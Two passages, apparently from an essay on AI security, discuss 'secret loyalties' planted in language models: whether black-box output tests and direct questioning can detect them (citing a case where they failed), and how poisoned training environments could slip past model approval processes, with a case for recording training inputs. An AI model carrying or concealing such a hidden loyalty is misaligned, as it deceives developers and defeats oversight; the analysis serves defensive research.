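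Writers disagree about auditing partly because they have different kinds of secret loyalty in mind. One view is that tests of a model's outputs could probably catch a secret loyalty today. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, such tests missed the loyalties in the test models, and direct questioning failed even when the auditors knew roughly what form the loyalty took. A broad loyalty affects many more conversations than a narrow one, so output tests might catch it even though they missed these.

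The most important disagreement about poisoned environments is over which part of an attack is hardest. One analysis argues that training a disloyal copy of a model is fairly easy but getting the company to adopt it as its main model is difficult, so developers should concentrate on how they approve new models for wide use. That reasoning applies to an insider with a private copy, but not to a poisoned environment in the main run, because the company will promote that model itself, for good reasons, and the approval process will work as intended. Records of what went into the run deserve priority against this second attack, because a developer can improve other defences later but can't go back and record which environments trained a model it has already released.
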